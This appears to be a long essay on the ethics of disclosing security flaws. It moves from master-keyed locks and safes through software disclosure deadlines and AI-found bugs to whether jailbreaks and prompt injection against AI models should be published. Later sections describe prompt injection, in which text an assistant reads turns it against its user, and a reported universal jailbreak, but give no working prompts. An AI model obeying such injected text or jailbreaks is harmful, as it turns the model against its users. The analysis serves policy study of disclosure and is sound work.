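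Blaze was less convincing about why the resistant designs failed. He blamed buyers' ignorance, but price may have mattered as much. The best-known alternative, the master-ring lock, has a separate mechanism for the master key, so the tenant's key reveals nothing about it. According to Robinson, these locks cost somewhat more than standard ones, and their designers wanted a richer hierarchy of keys, not protection against this attack. But someone who takes a master-ring lock apart can work out the master key more easily than with an ordinary lock.

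Seliber's experience with builders supports the same conclusion. Schlage recommended locks whose blank keys were harder to obtain, which would have added only 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of each door, but builders often told the company that they were not worried about ninjas. These locks made up just under a fifth of Schlage's lock sales. But a builder who had never heard of the flaw had little reason to pay even 1 per cent more. Ignorance and price probably both discouraged builders from choosing these locks, and nobody can now say what buyers would have chosen if locksmiths had told them about the flaw in 1950.

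### Which of the locksmiths' points survive

The argument about cost holds up best. Blaze accepted that people cannot disclose flaws in physical systems the way they disclose flaws in cryptography. He warned in his paper that once someone has made a master key, the owner may have to rekey every lock and hand out new keys, and the old locks remain exposed until the work is finished. Even Security Laboratories' *Part II Editorial Medeco* (2020), which accuses lock-makers of "irresponsible non-disclosure", concedes that responsible disclosure is not quite the same for locks as for software.

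But if locks are expensive to replace, that is all the more reason to warn people before they buy them. Each building that installed the ordinary system during the decades of silence added to the eventual cost of replacing them. Owners of existing systems also had options short of replacing everything. When Windle asked for advice after the news broke, David Lowell, the education manager of the Associated Locksmiths of America, suggested a separate master key for each floor or wing of a tall building, and outer doors that were not on the master system at all. His association could have recommended this to every building owner in the country years earlier without explaining how to make a master key.

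The claim that most users face no skilled attacker is true of ordinary burglary, but it matters less for master keys because their makers do not have to be skilled. Tobias thought the most likely culprit was an insider with ready access to a key and a lock, though he noted that an outsider could borrow the key to a restroom. Eastlake (2003), a contributor to the same mailing-list discussion, objected that a skilled person would find it faster to pick the lock. That may be so for one door on one occasion, but a master key opens every door in the system, as often as its holder likes and without leaving a trace. Sassaman's coat hanger example shows that an intruder can get into an office, but that does not reassure a tenant whose neighbour can walk in at will. Blaze wrote that whenever he finds a friend whose home has a master-keyed lock, he makes them change it to one with a single key.

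The locksmiths' weakest argument is that a trained trade can advise each customer. Locksmiths knew about this flaw but mostly hadn't told their customers, so the managers responsible for whole buildings didn't know to ask about it. Sassaman may be right that many owners would sensibly have decided to live with the risk, but they couldn't make that decision without knowing the risk existed.

The remaining objection is that publication teaches the method to people who would never have found it. Blaze did not deny this, and told Schwartz that there was no way to warn the good guys without also alerting the bad guys. But the objection is stronger against some kinds of publication than others. AT&T's fact sheet explained which systems were at risk and what owners could do, with only a rough idea of the technique, while the research paper gave the whole procedure.

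Blaze published the procedure mainly to educate, since he held that nobody can learn to defend a system without understanding how people attack it. There was also a practical reason, because locksmiths who denied that the method worked, or that it was easy, could have dismissed a bare warning, much as engineers in 1850 dismissed warnings about the Bramah and Chubb locks. But Tobias could vouch for the result, and so could Seliber, who taught the method, so the case for warning the public was much stronger than the case for publishing every step.

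AT&T's other justification, that secrecy was no longer possible, is also weaker than it sounds. Part of its evidence was that Blaze's own draft had leaked, though according to Schwartz the draft had not circulated widely. Sharing the draft privately with experts had made the secret harder to keep, and anyone who tries to warn a large trade in private faces the same problem.

### The quarrel over safes

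In December 2004 Blaze, by then at the University of Pennsylvania, posted a draft of *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) on his website. The paper surveys how safes and their combination locks fail, and Blaze wrote years later that he had produced it "partly out of spite". A few weeks after he posted it, the news site Slashdot linked to it, and around 50,000 people downloaded it in a weekend.

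Blaze (2005) writes in *The second sincerest form of flattery* that locksmiths then sent more hostile email and organised a letter-writing campaign to his head of department, his dean, the provost and the head of campus security. The university's own locksmith wrote regularly to complain that he was a dangerous menace. The administration forwarded these letters to Blaze, who taped them to his office door. Some complainants raised copyright concerns about the photographs of safe locks, apparently assuming he had copied them from a commercial source, but he had taken them all himself. The university left the paper up, but Blaze thought a more timid internet provider might have removed it until he could prove the pictures were his.

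The paper was largely complimentary about safes. It concluded that even fairly modest ones protect against someone who knows the secrets of safecracking, and Blaze knew of no technique that would open a decent safe quickly. In 2003 the locksmiths could point to a cheap and easy attack on most master-keyed buildings. The safe paper contained nothing comparable, yet many of them complained in the same terms. A post quoted in Boing Boing's *Locksmiths freak out over "Safecracking for the computer scientist"* (2005) accused Blaze of abusing a position of trust by "publishing trade secrets in the name of research". The writer seems to have objected to an outsider discussing the subject, whatever he had found.

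Some other critics had better reasons. In *'Safe cracking' article and matt Blaze*, a thread on a locksmithing forum, a former maintenance man named Evan claimed only that privacy about the construction of locks adds a "small amount" of security. He worried about people who would follow instructions without understanding them, in places where a lock was the only protection. His claim is plausible, though more so for a cheap door lock than for a good safe. A locksmith in the thread described himself as a middleman who could only fit what manufacturers made and customers could afford. Much of the trade's argument relied on a contrast between locks and software that was less sharp than either side usually admitted. When Evan objected that nobody can download a patch for a lock, Andy Dingley replied that much software is no easier to update, because it sits inside devices that don't change after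 they leave the factory.

The mildest criticism came from Joe Kesselman, another regular in locksmithing discussions. In *Blaze is still at it*, he wrote that he had glanced through the paper and found nothing the industry did not know, and that he would have given it a B-minus as graduate work. He was not sure he wanted to discourage Blaze, who might yet find something locksmiths had missed. He only wished Blaze would work with the security industry rather than against it. By then, software researchers had spent years arguing over how to work with the companies whose products they broke.

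## The case for telling the maker first: how software settled on deadlines

Software researchers, like locksmiths, at first shared security flaws through private channels. In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC, to coordinate the response to the next emergency. Anyone who found a flaw could report it to CERT/CC, which told the maker, set no deadline for a fix, and published an advisory when one was ready.

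Critics complained that makers left flaws unfixed for months or years while intruders used them. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where subscribers described flaws in detail, often with exploit code, and did not always wait for a fix. This practice was called full disclosure. In October 2000 CERT/CC moved partway towards it by announcing that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a fix, except in unusual circumstances.

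### Microsoft against "information anarchy"

The dispute resumed a year later, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread around the world. Scott Culp, who managed the Microsoft team that handled reports of flaws, blamed the people who published the flaws. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard to who might use them.

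He had better evidence than the locksmiths had produced. Each of the five worms he named exploited flaws in the way that previously published instructions described. Some of the worms used the same file names and exploit code as the published versions.

Culp then answered the arguments for publishing. An administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, he argued, just as someone with a headache can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause one. Publication had not frightened people into patching either. Makers had released fixes long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few customers had installed them. To those who wanted to put pressure on makers, he warned that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, makers would have to find other ways to protect their customers.

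He wanted finders to tell the maker and work with it while it prepared a patch. They would then publish which products had the flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how users could protect themselves. That gives users enough to act on without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

Large companies liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. This was a little unfair, since Culp had admitted that without flaws in the software there would have been no worms. The lack of a time limit was a more important problem with his essay. Finders who followed his advice would keep quiet until the patch was complete, and he did not explain what they should do if the maker never completed it.

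In his 2003 essay on locks, Schneier wrote that before people routinely published flaws, makers trusted in secrecy and did not bother to spend time and money on repairs, and customers who knew no better bought the products. He admitted that the case for secrecy is easier to explain to a layman. "Full disclosure is the worst we can do, except for everything else," he told a reporter (Fisher, 2003, *To Tell or Not to Tell*). He also claimed that by the time a flaw reaches the press, hackers already know it as folklore.

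The worms Culp cites are evidence against that last claim. Skilled intruders may well have known about the flaws already, but the people who wrote the worms seem to have worked from the published instructions. Schneier's point about makers is harder to dismiss, and Culp doesn't answer it in his essay.

Both men thought that customers should hear about flaws. Culp's main objection was to publishing instructions for exploiting them, while Schneier's was to keeping them secret. Reporting a flaw privately and then publishing it on a fixed date largely meets both objections, which helps to explain why so many finders adopted the practice.

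### One flaw, from the report to the worm

David Litchfield, co-founder of a small British security firm, found a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 that let an attacker take over a machine by sending it one short message. He reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in May 2002. Such a report normally contains enough detail for the maker to reproduce the flaw.

The maker then acknowledges the report, confirming that it has arrived and, after some checking, that the flaw is real. A finder who hears nothing can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to try reaching the maker. Meanwhile, both sides keep the flaw secret. This period, called the embargo, lasted about two months in this case.

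On 24 July 2002 Microsoft released the fix. In an accompanying advisory, it described the flaw, rated it critical, told customers what to install and thanked Litchfield. Such credit costs a maker nothing, and many finders receive no other reward. Litchfield then published his own account and sample exploit code.

Six months later, on 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread through machines whose owners had not installed the patch. According to Fisher, its author had used Litchfield's code as a template. Litchfield asked on Bugtraq whether releasing such code did more harm than good. Hundreds of people wrote to encourage him, though Bugtraq's readers were not a neutral sample. He and his brother decided to continue. He argued that if defenders could learn only from the exploits attackers used, they would always be a step behind.

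Litchfield and Microsoft had followed the procedure, and customers suffered anyway. Coordinated disclosure determines when to publish but not how much detail to publish, and Microsoft's advisory alone would have told every owner what to do. For the maker, the process also ends with the release of a patch, which protects customers only once it is installed.

### Why the maker should not choose the date

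Microsoft fixed the flaw Litchfield found fairly quickly, but a maker who controls the publication date has little reason to hurry. A repair takes engineers away from other work, needs testing and ends in a public admission of error. As long as the flaw stays secret, the harm from delay falls on customers, who can't complain about a risk they have never heard of. With a fixed publication date, delay also hurts the maker, because a late repair embarrasses it publicly.

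For more than a decade, Google's researchers let makers choose when flaws were made public, but many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy FAQ last revised in July 2025. They call this practice "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a name that most people now also use for arrangements with a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in its own and other companies' software since 2014, instead gave makers 90 days before it published the details. If a maker said it would not fix a flaw, the team published without waiting.

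By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws before Project Zero's 90-day deadline or within an extension. Google introduced the extension in February 2015, shortly after it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. Until November 2026, makers could get 14 more days if they promised a fix within that time. Of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted between the change and July 2025, 298 were still open on day 90, and makers fixed 238 of those in the extra 14 days.

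This looks very much like makers working to a deadline. But Google gave the extra days only to makers who expected to use them, and its figures do not show how fast the same makers would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline.

The team rarely makes exceptions, because makers would otherwise treat the date as negotiable. It extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, and the longest extension involved a flaw that no single company could repair.

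### When several makers share a flaw

In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about weaknesses in the way modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. The weaknesses, later named Spectre and Meltdown, could let one program read another's private data. Fixing them required changes by chip-makers, operating system and browser developers, and cloud providers. They all had to prepare their fixes in secret and release them together, because the first patch would alert attackers to the same weaknesses in everyone else's products.

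The embargo lasted 216 days. It was meant to end on 9 January 2018, but the companies had to publish on 3 January because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and begun to guess the reason. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws when the public did.

Google Project Zero normally reports a weakness only to the company that must write the fix, and asks it not to pass the report on unnecessarily. Project Zero has found that wider sharing under embargo leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who is told. But makers who build on that company's code then start work on the fix late. Willis (2025) pointed out that a fix which one maker sends to another does not help users until they can install it on their devices.

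Open-source software has a similar chain. Volunteers write much of the code, and companies and projects known as distributors package it for users. The distributors have a private mailing list for advance warnings, and anything members share there can stay secret for at most 14 days. The short limit leaves less time for leaks, but it depends on the fix being nearly finished.

### What the deadline gives attackers

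Critics who sympathise with makers object that deadlines will sometimes lead researchers to publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it. Google Project Zero replies that a few such cases make almost no difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and turning a report into a reliable attack takes a lot more work. Anyone skilled enough to do that work could find other flaws to use. Fixes also tend to arrive soon after the deadline, and attackers who use a published flaw are more likely to be caught.

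In 2025 this was a reasonable answer for the kind of flaw Project Zero reports, but a weaker one for flaws like the SQL Server one, which needed no chain. It also depended on the effort needed to build an exploit, which has since fallen. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, says AI models have made attackers so fast at working out a flaw from its patch that one can roughly assume no delay between a patch and an attack.

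This makes it more dangerous to publish a flaw without a fix, but also more dangerous to keep it secret, because attackers can use the same models to find it. Project Zero has concluded that the added danger of secrecy matters more.

### What the embargo keeps from users

The opposite objection is that the people at risk don't learn about the flaw for 90 days. Until then, they don't know to switch products, disconnect a machine or watch for signs of an attack, and new customers keep buying the product. If an attacker already knows about the flaw, the delay only keeps potential victims from finding out.

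One reply is that a warning without a remedy seldom helps, because an office can't stop using its operating system for three months. Finders also shorten the embargo when they have evidence of attacks. Google and Anthropic both allow seven days in that case. However, a finder may not know that attacks have begun.

Project Zero has also tried a compromise. Since July 2025, it has publicly announced each report of a flaw within about a week of making it, naming the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the change. In November 2026, the list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* showed that the team had reported flaws in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" and "Image Frameworks" on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

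The notice gives an attacker almost no useful information, since all large programs contain flaws, and it is almost no help to Mac owners. It is more useful to other makers who build on the same code, because they can ask what is coming, and to anyone who later wants to check how long the repair took.

### Whether embargoes still work when AI finds the flaws

Every embargo relies on the assumption that probably only the finder and the maker know about the weakness. In 2026, many of the people who run embargoes stopped believing this.

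Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, raised the problem in April on oss-security, a public mailing list about security flaws in open-source software. His opening message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) described an endless flood of reports from researchers who used AI models to search his projects' code. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them in secret.

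The next day Stanley added some practical reasons. His projects had so many secrets to keep that more of them were leaking by accident. Developers were pasting embargoed flaws into public AI services to get help with the repairs. If he made reports public on arrival, many more people could help fix the flaws.

Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel, had already gone further. Tarreau (2026) wrote in the same thread that embargoes "now play against security", because users remain exposed to anyone who finds the same problem while the maintainers wait. He releases a fix at once, after removing needless detail from its description. He also doubted that the strength of the AI model mattered much, since a determined person could run a small one several times. Jacob Bachmeyer recommended refusing embargoes for all such flaws, because a maintainer can't know who else has used the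 same tool and said nothing.

Others defended the embargo. Greg Dahlman distinguished a flaw that someone finds by running a small free model on a home computer from one that takes tens of thousands of dollars in computing time to find. He also thought that abandoning embargoes would not get flaws fixed, because AI had made reports easier to produce without making repairs equally easy, and each public warning would interrupt the people doing the repairs. Some of Stanley's colleagues argued that saying someone else could find a flaw with the same expensive tool is only saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

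In May, the Linux kernel's maintainers began requiring anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, a rule Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation*. Tom's Hardware quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as writing that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". The security team had seen such bugs arrive from several researchers at once, often on the same day. People who report to a private list cannot see what others have sent, so the maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates.

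But under the rule, finders also should not publish a reproducer, which is code that triggers the bug, and should offer it to the maintainers in private. The kernel's maintainers no longer try to keep the flaw secret, but they still try to keep the reproducer from spreading.

This seems right for the kernel, where hundreds of people run the same models on the same code, but less obviously right for a little-known program that only one researcher has examined. Nobody in the thread offered a measured rate of rediscovery, and the rate probably varies a lot with the software's popularity. Whether a bug was found with AI is a convenient proxy for how easy it was to find, but Dahlman's example shows that the two don't always match.

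Fixing flaws quietly and quickly also causes problems for distributors, the next makers in the chain. Yves-Alexis Perez, whom the kernel maintainer Greg KH quotes in the thread, pointed out that when Tarreau leaves the security details out of a fix, distributors may not realise it is urgent. They have no time to study every change in every project, and without a private warning they miss some. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, published by the distributor Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that relies on people and trust.

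### Keeping the finder's tool private

In April 2026 Anthropic applied a kind of embargo to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted the makers of the most important software to be able to search their own code before attackers had anything as capable.

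Schneier and David Lie, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), called this in many respects the responsible disclosure researchers had long urged, and thought it sensible to start with the largest makers. But they objected that one private company was deciding whose software to protect first. Makers of medical devices and industrial control systems, whose code differs most from what the model learned on, had to wait. The head start may also have been short, because the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. By October Anthropic was extending access to more vetted security teams, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws.

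Finding flaws was no longer the hard part. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, and it reported the results to the maintainers after outside firms had checked them. The totals come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), as recorded by Coopersmith (2026) for May and by *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, for August.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Open-source projects | Known to be patched |
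|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 |
| 26 August | 2,300 | 392 | 421 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 |

Anthropic had sent more than half of the last row's reports in the previous ten weeks, which makes that row look worse than it is. But even if all 629 patches repaired flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of the flaws reported by that date would still have been open, as far as Anthropic knew, after more than five months. By contrast, makers had missed Project Zero's deadline less than 5 per cent of the time.

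The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed. The two totals were probably counted differently, but both are small. VulnCheck also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service that sends its results without human review.

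Deadlines work on makers who could repair a flaw but would rather work on something else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a deadline does not give them more time. AI may help here as well. On the oss-security mailing list, Jeffrey Walton passed on Anthropic's advice to use models to sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, but warned that a project then needs very thorough tests, because people will check less of the work.

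The embargo also made it hard to judge Anthropic's claims. The company could not publish details of unfixed flaws without exposing users, so outsiders had to take most of its results on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) suspected something "fishy" in data that showed so many flaws and almost no patches. Withholding details to protect users can also shield a company's publicity from scrutiny, and readers can't tell the difference until the company releases the details.

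### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 both Google and Anthropic responded by giving makers less time. Google's Project Zero had allowed makers 90 days to release a fix, then given users 30 days to install it before publishing the details. If a fix came out on day 83, for example, the team published on day 113. Under the rule in force since 13 November, it publishes on day 90 whether or not a fix exists, and makers can no longer ask for 14 more days. It still makes a few exceptions, chiefly for flaws that attackers are already using or that others have made public. The 90-day period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

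Silvanovich explains that the extra 30 days had come to give users a false sense of secrecy, since attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. The team was also finding several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer argue with makers about whether each one counted as fixed, which doesn't matter under the new rule.

Makers told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws while companies were still speeding up their work. They also feared that engineers would fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones from other finders, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. The gradual schedule is a concession to these worries, but it doesn't solve the problem of priorities, which arises whenever only some reports have a deadline.

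Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws the company reports from January 2027. The company says more flaws are being rediscovered as models improve, though it gives no figures. It will allow longer for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

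Project Zero does not vary its deadline with a flaw's severity, arguing that severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That is true, but expected harm depends on damage as well as likelihood, so a severe flaw does deserve a faster repair. Whether it should also be published earlier is less clear, because publishing a severe flaw that is still unrepaired does more damage too.

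Anthropic also disclosed that it had not enforced its old deadline. Some serious flaws had gone more than 90 days without a public report, and Anthropic was giving their maintainers another 30 days. This was considerate towards volunteers, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without publication may not take the next one seriously.

### A legal duty to report attacks

Finders set all these deadlines themselves, and no maker has to accept them, but European Union law now imposes reporting deadlines on makers. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required a company that learns of attacks exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification must follow within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.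 The company must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

While the law was still in draft, security experts objected that it would tell government agencies about unfixed flaws early, and that the agencies might leak them or use them for spying. On the other hand, makers can no longer keep known attacks to themselves until a patch is ready. But the duty to report a flaw begins only when someone exploits it. If a researcher finds a flaw that nobody seems to have exploited, Article 14 sets no date for publishing it, so the researcher still has to choose one.

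## The case for a different rule in AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing English, but withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. OpenAI's critics also drew their arguments from software security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that OpenAI was waiting several months when software researchers often waited only about a month.

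In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, agreed that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. But they attributed this to particular facts about software, such as how easy it is to patch, and argued that AI researchers could not assume the same facts held for their own work.

### What publication gives each side

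Publication does less harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They would exclude the common argument that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow and understand research, and on whether the publication contains everything they need. Defensive knowledge can help them too, since a detector's design may show how to avoid it.

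Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. The zone is wider when the discovery is very difficult, because even capable attackers could not have made it themselves. It also widens when the publication includes ready-made code, which people with hardly any skill can run. A jailbreak prompt that anyone can paste has the same effect.

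Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge, or may be unable to use it. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask three further things about the defence:

- **Resources for finding a solution.** How many more people will work on the problem once they know about it?
- **Availability of a solution.** Can a superficial change remove the weakness, or is it part of the basic design? Can anyone detect the attack, and would detecting it be enough? Some attacks are so powerful that they overwhelm any defence.
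- **Cost of spreading the solution.** Can one organisation impose the change, or must thousands of people each make it, and will they want to?

Software flaws do well on most of these points. Other people can often find the same flaw, a patch may take only weeks and usually removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast them with Blaze's master-key flaw, where somebody has to change each lock by hand. Their extreme case is nuclear engineering in the 1960s, when a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better bunker.

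They thought AI research was often closer to these harder cases because people misuse AI to exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no company can patch people's habit of recognising colleagues by their voices. Detectors helped less than people hoped. When Grover's makers filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many new examples. The defenders were often large technology companies, which were the most likely to discover the same things without publication.

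Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in software. The only benefit of publishing they considered was security, so their conclusion is not a complete argument for secrecy.

### From fake text to jailbreaks

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research in general, before there were chat models to jailbreak. Their main reason for pessimism doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak is a weakness in the AI system itself, which somebody might repair, unlike the trust people place in a familiar voice.

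Their factors are still useful but give mixed results. Publishing a weakness in a hosted model adds few repairers, because outsiders can suggest a remedy but only the developer can install it. The developer can usually block a particular prompt but cannot remove the general weakness behind it. How hard it is to distribute a repair depends almost entirely on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

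*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied the same factors to open-weight models and added that users may have less motive to install a safety update than a software patch. A patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update usually stops a model from doing something it did before. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator, for example, has a reason to keep the old version.

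In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) take this further. When a software user installs a patch, attackers have one fewer target. But when an honest user of an open-weight model installs a fix for a jailbreak, nobody becomes safer, because that user was never going to attack anyone and an attacker has no reason to update their own copy. Zingg and colleagues also argue that light retraining is unreliable and sometimes only hides the weakness better. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do after every discovery.

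Other researchers have tried to extend software's disclosure procedure to AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for flaws in machine-learning models, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) offers a reporting system built on the same practice. Both concede that existing arrangements have few precedents for such flaws.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want less secrecy in AI. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) makes this case for prompt injection, in which text that an AI assistant reads, such as a web page, makes it act against its user. The essay calls these attacks "demonstrations" of risks that makers chose to take and users have to live with. It argues that organisations need to see them to make informed choices, and Hobbs would have agreed. The argument works well for prompt injection,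 since readers are the potential victims and can stop using the assistant, but less well for jailbreaks, whose potential victims may not use the model at all.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, had already tried to explain why fields disagree about secrecy. Computer experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagined a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but it stops working once survivors tell their friends where it is. Secrecy works much better against a first attack than against repeated ones, and people can attack most software repeatedly with little effort.

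In 2004 he published a fuller model that sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy is best in the military case and openness in the open-source case. When information would greatly help both attackers and defenders, it is sensible to share it only with selected defenders. Farber (2004), in *Interesting article on security and disclosure*, passed on Swire's abstract, which gives the FBI and the CIA as an example. A private report to a software maker serves the same purpose.

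Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can warn them without also alerting attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. Lock owners meet all three conditions. A hosted model has one main defender, its developer, whom the finder can contact directly and who can impose a repair on every user. Swire's reasoning therefore favours telling only the developer.

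The pit is also a useful analogy for safeguards. An attacker can try thousands of prompts on a hosted model, so its developer can't rely on keeping the safeguards secret. But Swire pointed out that if a defender keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones, every attack resembles a first attack. The developer of a hosted model can do this by changing its classifiers. The developer of an open-weight model has to build all its safeguards before release, and anyone can then study them at leisure.

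Swire's model is weak in that it depends on estimating what attackers know. The security specialist Adam Shostack, reviewing the model in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), thought this was harder to estimate than Swire had allowed, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions. Swire agreed in reply that it was often hard. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, attacked Swire's comparison of computers with physical things, because people notice when somebody steals their chair but may not notice when somebody hacks them. For the same reason, a developer who sees no sign of a jailbreak in use can't conclude that nobody is using it.

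### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let *k* be the share of would-be attackers who know about a flaw if the finder reports it privately, and *p* the share who know after publication. Let *Ts* be the number of months until repair under private reporting, and *Tp* the number after publication. If harm is proportional to how many attackers know and for how long, publication reduces it when

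*p* × *Tp* < *k* × *Ts*.

Each product measures exposure, and a value of 6 is equivalent to every would-be attacker knowing about the flaw for six months. Repair has to mean that people are protected, because, as the Slammer worm showed, a patch can exist without protecting them. Normally *p* is larger than *k*. For software, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

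All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Exposure if published (*p* × *Tp*) | Exposure if kept private (*k* × *Ts*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock flaw that makers have long ignored | 0.6 × 120 = 72 | 0.3 × 600 = 180 | Publish |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model, prompt developer | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Report privately |
| Same jailbreak, silent developer | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | Publish |

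For the lock, publication doubles the share of attackers who know the weakness but cuts the time to repair from 50 years to ten. Publication would still be better if owners took 24 years to replace their locks. But if it did not speed up replacement at all, exposure would be 0.6 × 600 = 360, twice as much as under secrecy. When the locksmiths objected to the cost, they were in effect claiming that *Tp* is nearly as long as *Ts*.

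A developer that acts promptly fixes the jailbreak in about two weeks after a private report and in three days after publication. Publication makes the fix about five times faster, but eight times as many attackers know about the jailbreak, so publishing does more harm. The margin is narrow and depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery. If 17 per cent of attackers already knew about the jailbreak, instead of 10 per cent, publishing would do less harm.

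With the silent developer, publication still multiplies the number of informed attackers by eight, but the repair comes 60 times sooner. Some real developers do stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that Barton-Cooper, a critic of current jailbreak reporting, sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites an earlier case in which even major providers were slow to respond. A developer may also want silence for reasons unrelated to safety. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire extended his model and treated the wish to beat competitors as a separate motive for secrecy.

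Finders seldom know in advance which kind of developer they have. Suppose a finder reports privately and publishes after one month if nothing has happened. With the prompt developer, exposure is still 0.05. With the silent one, it is 0.1 for the month of waiting plus 0.08 after publication, or 0.18. That is more than with immediate publication but much less than 0.6. On these numbers, the deadline produces less exposure on average than immediate publication as long as fewer than about 23 per cent of developers are silent.

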